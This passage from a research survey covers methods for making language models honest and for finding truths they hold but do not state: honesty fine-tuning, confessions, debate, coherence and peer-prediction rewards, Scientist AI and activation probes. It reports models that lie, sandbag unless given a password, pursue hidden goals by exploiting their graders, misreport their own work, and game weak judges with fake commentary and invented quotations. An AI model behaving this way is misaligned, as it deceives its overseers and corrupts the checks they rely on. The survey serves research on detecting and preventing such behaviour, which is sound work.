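The last row of the table matters when comparing models of different sizes. Small models give less consistent answers to the neutral questions, so there are fewer cases in which MASK can detect a lie. This could explain part of the finding, mentioned in the first section, that models trained with more computing power were less honest.

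### Training deliberately dishonest models to be honest

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared many ways of making a model honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used versions of Claude in five situations where they lie:

- The model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, as in MASK.
- It answers multiple-choice questions correctly when someone asks neutrally, but incorrectly when the user mentions a plan to cause harm. The researchers began each answer for the model, so that it couldn't refuse.
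- It solves maths problems well only if the prompt contains a password.
- It follows encrypted instructions and denies knowing about them.
- It pursues a hidden goal that it has learned to conceal. The goal involves exploiting flaws in the models that score its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong.

The researchers specially trained the models for the last three of the five situations. They ruled out any method that used correct answers from any of the five, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the model's answers. This rule also helps separate lies from mistakes, because a model that gives more true answers after training on unrelated examples must already have known them.

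The numerical test for the multiple-choice and maths questions included only questions that the model got right at least 75% of the time in the neutral version or with the password. The model counted as honest on a question if its accuracy fell by less than 20 percentage points under pressure or without the password.

The best training method was to fine-tune the models on answers that admit to deceptive instructions or to earlier lies. For this, the researchers generated about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception, such as an instruction for a car-repair assistant to play down serious safety faults. The training raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encourages honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as computer code, helped much less, so the models weren't simply forgetting how to lie.

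Scores varied widely around the average. The best combination reached about 80% or more in three of the situations but scored lowest on the hidden goal, which is closest to what an auditor would look for. Fine-tuning alone reached 36% there, and prompting alone reached 10%. The researchers also can't be sure how much access a model has to its own goals, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%.

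Steering the activations towards honesty helped, but less than fine-tuning or the best prompts. This seems to conflict with the 2026 experiment in which steering greatly raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on MASK. The two experiments used different models and steering directions. Wang and colleagues derived their direction from a single pair of examples, and they warn that some of the failed methods might work with more development.

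They also tried to detect lies by asking the lying model whether a transcript contained false statements. This worked fairly well, even for models they had trained to lie. A randomly chosen lie got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer 82% of the time, or 88% with an honesty-trained model as the judge. So a model trained to lie in one context doesn't necessarily keep up the lie in another. But nobody had trained these models to defend their lies consistently, and a model trained to do so might be much harder to catch.

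### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated on the task.

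In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not followed the instruction.

Averaged over tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations it failed to confess would be 8.8% if it broke an instruction in half of its responses, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

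In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this is because an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. That may not remain true for more capable models, and OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so the user still receives the flawed answer unless the developer acts on the confession.

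### Sincere mistakes

When confessions failed, the cause was usually ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. Honesty training in general can't fix undetected mistakes. If a model has learned that Napoleon was born in 1768 rather than 1769, then 1768 is its honest answer, and an honesty reward won't correct it.

Advocates can answer that larger models, search and databases already reduce mistakes, but that a model that lies about a fact it represents needs a different remedy. A confession could flag a date the model is unsure of, but not a wrong date it is confident about.

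Wang and colleagues have a larger hope of getting truthful answers to questions that people can't check. They imagine a "truth serum" that makes a model's text truthful to the best of its knowledge, and they think it would be valuable even if the resulting model were too impaired to sell. Developers could use that model to audit the original, or to grade the original's answers during training. For both uses, it would need to be honest about things such as hidden goals or flaws in its own work, which matters much more than knowing facts such as Napoleon's birthday. The researchers haven't tested whether it would stay honest as part of a training reward, which would give the model being trained an incentive to learn how to fool it.

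## Training for truth when nobody can check the answer

A model can most easily fool its grader when nobody knows the right answer. Rewards for correct answers need an answer key, and rewards for accurate claims need a source to check them against. Many important questions have neither, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a summary of a thousand pages leaves out something that matters. Forecasts can be scored once the event has happened. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post on ways of measuring and training truth-seeking, reports that rewarding forecasts with the Brier score improved a model's calibration and its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For most other questions, developers fall back on a judge, either a person or another model.

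### Persuading the judge

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers the judge approves of, whether or not they are true. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of plainly worded wrong ones, and 95% of wrong ones that confidently claim someone has already checked them. A model that answers plainly and gets half of its questions right would have 55% of its answers accepted. It would have 95% accepted if it got every question wrong and always added the false claim.

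Something close to this happened in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), which trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert commentary that posed as the judge's own, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained it. Over the whole run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising approval and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

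Having the judge reason before scoring doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against such judges learned to earn high scores by writing misleading answers, which also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark. Human judges may not be much harder to mislead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI shifted people's views on policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, though changing someone's view on policy isn't the same as getting them to accept a false answer.

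A judge can also do damage when the model isn't exploiting it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or abstain, with other models as judges. One model's 750 training questions included 12 that it answered correctly about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. On new questions, the trained model refused to give 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still knew most of them. The problem did not show up in the overall accuracy and abstention rates.

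### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping a human judge by having two models debate. Both models see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short arguments. The judge then picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods.

In the example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument, which the debaters supply, to a point that is easy to settle.

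Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why a short debate can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total into the numbers below 50 and the rest. If she says 15 and 11, the second figure is wrong, so Bob challenges it and she has to split that range too. After a few more rounds, she is left claiming that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13.

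Telling the truth is the winning strategy in a debate if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and if the judge can recognise a good refutation. They proved that, with perfect players, a judge with limited computing time could settle far harder problems through debate than by checking answers directly. But their proof allows the honest player an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest player needs only a manageable amount, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially more.

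The best-known experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read a science-fiction story and quote from it, while the judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and the debate. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one of the two answers, which was wrong half the time. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

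| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 |

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater defending the right answer more than the one defending the wrong answer. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the lone adviser more persuasive. This is good evidence for the central claim, but the setting suited debate, since the judges couldn't see the story and the debaters could supply verified quotations from it.

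Results are more mixed when the judge has all the information it needs but reasons less well than the models it judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave weaker models a programming or logic problem, a stronger model's solution and a critic's opinion of it. It also used a fairer comparison, in which the lone adviser defended its own solution instead of an assigned one. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

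*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied judges who may start out wrong. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the human judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly. The AI judges were given no particular starting beliefs.

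| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People improved, but even after the debate they did only modestly better than random guessing. The weakest AI judge in the table started out fairly accurate and ended up doing about as well as random guessing, which is worrying for the hope that weak models can supervise strong ones.

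These experiments all measure how well debate informs a judge, but Kenton and colleagues used debate as a training objective. One copy of a model, Alice, solves a maths problem, and another copy, Bob, criticises the solution. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Both copies share the same weights, so the model practises both solving problems and finding mistakes.

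With debate, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it faced the judge alone and 77.3% when it trained on the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Debate also worked when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

In early runs without a word limit, however, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favours length. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Training was stable with a limit of 150 words or less, but such a limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Against a deliberately weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply partly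 made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton's team also describes a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Debate can fail even with an unbiased judge. A dishonest debater might give an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the bad step, and a judge who treats that failure as proof will pick the wrong side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) calls these obfuscated arguments and leaves testing whether they are a problem in practice to later work on harder questions. Maths problems with short answers are a mild test of that. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some evidence about lying itself. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed,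 but their arguments against their beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality.

### Labels that predict one another

A debate still needs a judge to decide who won. Methods based on agreement try to avoid needing one by looking for answers that fit together. The hope is that true answers fit together better than false ones do, much as honest witnesses tell compatible stories without coordinating.

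*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies this to questions with a fixed set of labels, such as true and false. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. One can write the second requirement, called mutual predictability, as

score = Σ ln *p*(label *i* | question *i*, all the other questions and labels)

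Suppose the model has to label three popular beliefs as true or false: that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and that people use only a tenth of their brains. All three are false. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the model's probability for one label given the other two.

| Labels | Probability of each label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False, false, false | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.67 |
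| True, false, false | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | −3.00 |
| True, true, true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 |

The method rightly rejects the mixed labels. But in this example it ranks the set with every label wrong above the set with every label right, because people who believe one of these myths tend to believe the others, and the model was trained on text by many such people. The method selects the true labels only if they are the pattern that best fits what the pretrained model has learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a theoretical case for relying on the pretrained model here, since it is the best available approximation of the process that produced the data. That is a reason to use the model as a guide, but the same data includes the myths.

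The practical results are still encouraging. The 2025 paper reports matching or exceeding human supervision, and an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that was trained without human labels performed about as well as its counterpart trained with them. For free-text answers, a simpler method approximates the same search. The model answers every question once, then repeatedly rewrites each answer with all the others in view. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking* found that this helped with only one of the failings it examined, a tendency to choose acceptable answers over well-supported ones. It also found that models with more mutually predictable answers ranked higher on LMArena, but that ranking comes from users' votes, so it may reflect their preferences more than the truth.

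Yue and Vance tried a still simpler kind of agreement, rewarding a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training, and for abstaining where the samples disagreed. On new questions, the resulting models scored within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of models trained with the answer key, averaged over six combinations of model and dataset. This is partly because training with the answer key taught the models very little that carried over, correcting only about one extra answer in a hundred. In both cases, the models mostly learned to do in one attempt what they could already do by answering 32 times and abstaining when the answers disagreed. The reward also reinforces any mistake that most of a model's samples share, such as giving 1768 as the year of Napoleon's birth.

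Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee independent judgments either. Yue and Vance had five judges from different companies vote on the answers about former capitals, and the majority still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct ones. The trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could have named correctly.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction also relies on agreement, but it scores a report by how informative it is about somebody else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. A second, the expert, then predicts what a third, the target, will say. The source scores well if its answer improves the prediction. With a logarithmic score, this is

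score = ln *p*(target's report | source's report) − ln *p*(target's report)

Suppose the expert gives a 40% chance that the target will date Napoleon's birth to 1769. The expert then sees the source's answer and raises the chance to 80%. If the target does answer 1769, the source earns ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. If the source's answer had instead lowered the chance to 20%, the source would have lost 0.69. Computing these scores doesn't require knowing when Napoleon was born. A source that only repeats what the expert already expects earns nothing, unlike in a majority vote.

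Telling the truth is the best strategy if the other models report honestly and what they know depends on the facts. Then the facts are the main thing their reports have in common, and a source that reveals them makes the others easier to predict. But if the target has learned the wrong year, the incentive reverses. A source that answers 1768 and raises the expert's probability for that year from 40% to 80% earns the same 0.69 for a false answer. Models that learn from similar text will often share errors like this, and models that train together could also settle on a convention unrelated to the truth.

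*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method is effective and resists deception by stronger models. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking* had poor results with a related method, which scored answers by how much they helped another model predict outside information, such as web search results. The scores depended heavily on which model made the predictions and had no correlation with LMArena rankings. The post suggests that accidental associations between words may have affected the scores far more than the content did. The lack of correlation matters less, for the reason given above, but a score that changes with the predictor would make a poor reward.

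### Scientist AI

A judge can be fooled, and a group of models can share a mistake. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the research organisation LawZero, wants to remove a model's incentive to please anyone. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all the data, instead of predicting what a person would write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal argument for it.

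The main change is to the training data. Next-word training teaches an ordinary model to repeat sentences such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". Scientist AI would handle such a sentence in four steps.

1. Rewrite the sentence as a record that someone said it, with the author, source and date. The record is true even if the claim is false. Only direct measurements, computations that someone has run and proven statements go into the data as plain facts.
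2. Add a hidden variable for the claim itself, "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is true". Another part of the system, the Explainer, proposes further hidden statements that might explain the record, for example that people repeat what their parents told them.
3. Train the Predictor to assign probabilities to these statements so that together they account for the records and the measurements.
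4. To get an answer, ask for the probability of the claim, not for the probability that somebody would make it.

Bayes' rule shows why the many web pages that repeat the myth needn't decide the matter. Suppose the claim starts at even odds. Because people copy each other, the pages would be almost as likely to exist if the claim were false, say 80%, as if it were true, say 90%. Medical measurements that show no extra arthritis would be 90% likely if it were false and 10% likely if it were true. The odds in favour are then

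(0.9/0.8) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.125

which is a probability of about 11%.

In the second part of the design, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone reads its answer. This rules out rewarding it for a judge's approval, and developers can't choose between versions by how well they perform once deployed. Later events can enter the data only as ordinary observations for a future training run. The Predictor may estimate how a reader will react to a prediction, but training doesn't reward it for any particular reaction. Separate code would handle planning and withhold answers that the Predictor estimates are too likely to cause harm.

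Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training loss, and *C* is how much training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgements, and that *C* is small because nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors. They don't measure either number. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the system could still get Napoleon's birthday wrong.

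Truthfulness depends on the assumption that the truth of a claim is usually the best explanation of the evidence, so that the hidden variable comes to stand for truth. In mathematics and experimental science, proofs and measurements constrain what the variable means. Where the data is almost entirely people's statements, "X is true" might come to mean something like "experts accept X", which could explain what people write just as well. Evans's question about GPT-3, whether it knows an answer or only what a scientist would say, would then apply to Scientist AI too. Bengio and colleagues reply that one notion of truth for all subjects is a simpler explanation than a separate one for each, and that the common structure of language should extend that notion to fields without measurements. They present both as premises that still need testing. They also accept that the system could hold beliefs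 it never puts into words, and that even the ideal answer can be wrong if the data is poor or the starting assumptions are bad.

So far, Scientist AI is supported mostly by argument. The 2026 paper sets out what the rewriting step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. That step would have to handle jokes, partial quotations and claims with no clear source from across the internet. Debate has been used in at least one successful training run, on maths problems whose answers somebody could check.

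## Do models already hold the truths they fail to state?

Scientist AI would have to learn to represent truth through a new kind of training, whereas steering and honesty training assume that ordinary models already represent it. If a model doesn't hold the right answer, these methods can't elicit it, and the developer has to supply the fact or teach the model to abstain.

### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model about its own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer, then asked whether it was true and measured the probability of "True", or P(True). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, and P(True) also gave encouraging results on open-ended questions. The researchers then trained models to predict P(IK), the probability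 that they know the answer ("I know"), before proposing an answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated on them.

These results suggest that a model can often recognise a bad answer. But a model could rate 1768 as a doubtful birth year for Napoleon without having the correct year, 1769, stored anywhere.

### Searching for consistent answers

A model's judgment of its own answer is also output, and may be as unreliable as the answer itself. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the truth from a model's activations, using a probe trained without labels for which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be true answers to the same question.

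For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they run the model on one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". From each text's activations they subtract the average for all texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply learn which word came last. The probe then outputs *p*⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and *p*⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training lowers the average over all questions of

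loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

| *p*⁺ ("Yes, cats are mammals") | *p*⁻ ("No, they aren't") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

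The last row is wrong about cats but has the same loss as the first. Because a probe that is always wrong can have the same loss as one that is always right, Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained with the right labels scored 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to make the models give more wrong answers. This didn't work on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with the model still representing the truth. However, most of the datasets ask about a text in the prompt,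 such as whether a film review is positive, so the results are only weak evidence about facts stored in the weights.

The more serious problem is that many things besides truth are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed". A probe that outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question, has a loss of zero.

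The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. They then replaced the random words with the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

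*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes a fix for CCS, attributes the method's failure to the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference between the two texts once CCS has removed the difference in their final words. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated searches to have similar problems, because a language model also represents what other people believe.

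### Truth directions

Labelled examples reduce this problem, because a probe trained to separate known truths from falsehoods can't do so by detecting an unrelated feature. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) concluded from such probes and from causal experiments that large enough models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. If one direction worked for every subject, a developer could find it with easy questions and use it on hard ones.

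*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked how well these probes transfer by comparing them with a classifier that uses only the wording. Probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers correctly classified 97% of statements about translations, while the wording-only classifier got 49%. This is impressive because the two subjects have almost nothing in common. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements with a 13-billion-parameter model, and 55% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe on the smaller model labeled most statements backwards. It may have learned whether the first number is bigger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

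The word "not" can cause the same reversal. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. One probe correctly classified 82.6% of scientific facts but only 40.8% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%, depending on the layer.

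Newer work suggests that part of the problem is which layers researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified negated statements backwards between layers 4 and 10, but classified them well in the middle layers. The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers, though they also used a different model and a more complicated kind of probe. Poulis and colleagues also found truth directions less reliable when the model has to work something out, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

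*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad and narrow truth directions exist side by side. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but not to sycophantic lies. The researchers collected these lies by asking the model science questions, asking again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and keeping the cases where the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth rated a lie as less truthful than an honest answer only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. A lie detector would be especially useful in these cases, because the model had given a different answer before the user pressed it.

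Post-training seems to make this worse. For probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth, the corresponding figure in the same 70-billion-parameter model was 74% before post-training and 62% after.

A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. But steering along it made the model slightly worse, while steering along narrower directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers. The model may not use a direction when it answers, even if a probe can read truth from it.

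### Detecting the model's own errors

Truth directions concern statements that a researcher gives the model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether the model's own answers were wrong. The probes worked best at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA with Mistral 7B, a probe at those words ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 71% for a probe at the end of the response and 75% for the best method that used only the output probabilities.

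These probes also seemed to transfer between datasets, but when Orgad and colleagues subtracted what the output probabilities already showed, little transfer remained except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several separate signals of truth. A developer could still use a probe for a subject such as medicine, but would need labelled medical examples to train it.

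### Facts that never come out

A probe can detect an error without the model holding the right answer. To test for the answer itself, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had probes rank many possible answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as

*K* = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

where each pair consists of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They compute *K* from what a user could observe, such as the probability of each answer or P(True), and again from a linear probe on the activations. If the probe gives a higher *K* than any of the observable methods, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

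In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Method of ranking | Pairs ranked correctly | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
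| Probability, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| P(True) | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best observable method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These figures compare two scores, so they don't mean that 40% of a model's facts are hidden. The most direct measure of hidden facts is the share of questions, 9%, for which the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

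Using this knowledge is harder. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. A developer who already had the right answer wouldn't need the model, but a search engine could supply candidates without identifying the right one. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on other questions about the same four relations. Given Orgad and colleagues' results, it may not work on unrelated questions.

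### What larger models hold

Outsiders can't probe the activations of closed models, but they can test whether a model that fails to state a fact in one context states it in another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

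They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions without the passage, two in each direction. In every case, more than half of the gradable responses to a question must be right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts, and even with reasoning they failed on 11–12%. Obscurity affected recall much more than encoding, as these percentages for Gemini 3 Pro show. Popular facts come from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and rare ones from the least-viewed fifth.

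| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 |

Reasoning helps surprisingly often, given that none of these facts takes several steps to work out. In models built to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they didn't encode. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning helps a model find a stored fact, much as people try to remember a name by retracing where they heard it. The models also did no worse on reversed questions than on the original ones when they could choose from several options, which suggests they had stored the connection.

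The definitions make the gap look wider than it might otherwise. A model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tests but must answer all four knowledge questions, so three correct answers still count as a failure. The passage may also make an answer easier to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Facts from Wikipedia are also easier for a model to encode, since other pages repeat many of them. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is much more likely to be missing from the model.

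### Three kinds of missing answer

The evidence supports treating false answers as a mix of different cases. The table lists three and gives the share of Calderon and colleagues' facts in each for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Case | Typical sign | Share of Wikipedia facts | Suitable fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known but unsaid | The right answer appears in another context or after reasoning | 11–12% with reasoning, about 25–34% without | Reasoning, steering, honesty training |
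| Unknown and recognised as unknown | Answers vary, or internal confidence is low | At most 2–5%, together with the next row | Rewards for abstaining, checks on agreement, a search when unsure |
| Unknown but confidently asserted | The same wrong answer every time | Included above | Editing, retrieval, a database |

The first row covers two failures. A sycophantic model gives the right answer when someone asks neutrally, so rewarding honest reports could help. A model that can't recall 1769 may give 1768 however neutrally someone asks. By the MASK benchmark's standard, 1768 is that model's belief, so an honesty reward would not correct it. Reasoning is the better-tested remedy, though it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

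On harder questions, far more answers fall into the second row. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points when it guessed instead. So it would have got roughly nine in ten of those questions wrong, and abstaining was the right response to them. Some of its wrong answers must belong in the third row, but for others the model may be able to recall the fact in a different context.

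Ordinary scoring doesn't show whether a model that gives a wrong answer holds the right one. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) improves on plain accuracy by adding the share of questions a model rightly refuses to the share it answers correctly, but its score still counts all wrong answers the same.

Confident errors are also the hardest to detect from a model's internal states. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict what kind of answers a model would give to a question across 30 samples. The probes were fairly good at identifying questions that drew many different answers, scoring 0.84 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer. A developer who relies on internal signs of doubt will therefore miss many of the errors that most need outside facts.

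### A test for one model

A developer with access to a model's activations could measure how many of its errors are recoverable. The developer would first take questions that the model gets wrong and ask them again neutrally, with time to reason, to find the answers that it can give but didn't. For each remaining question, the developer would mix the right answer with several dozen plausible wrong ones and have a probe rank them. The probe should be trained on other subjects, and it should first pass the checks that earlier probes failed, including handling negated statements and ignoring an irrelevant opinion in the prompt.

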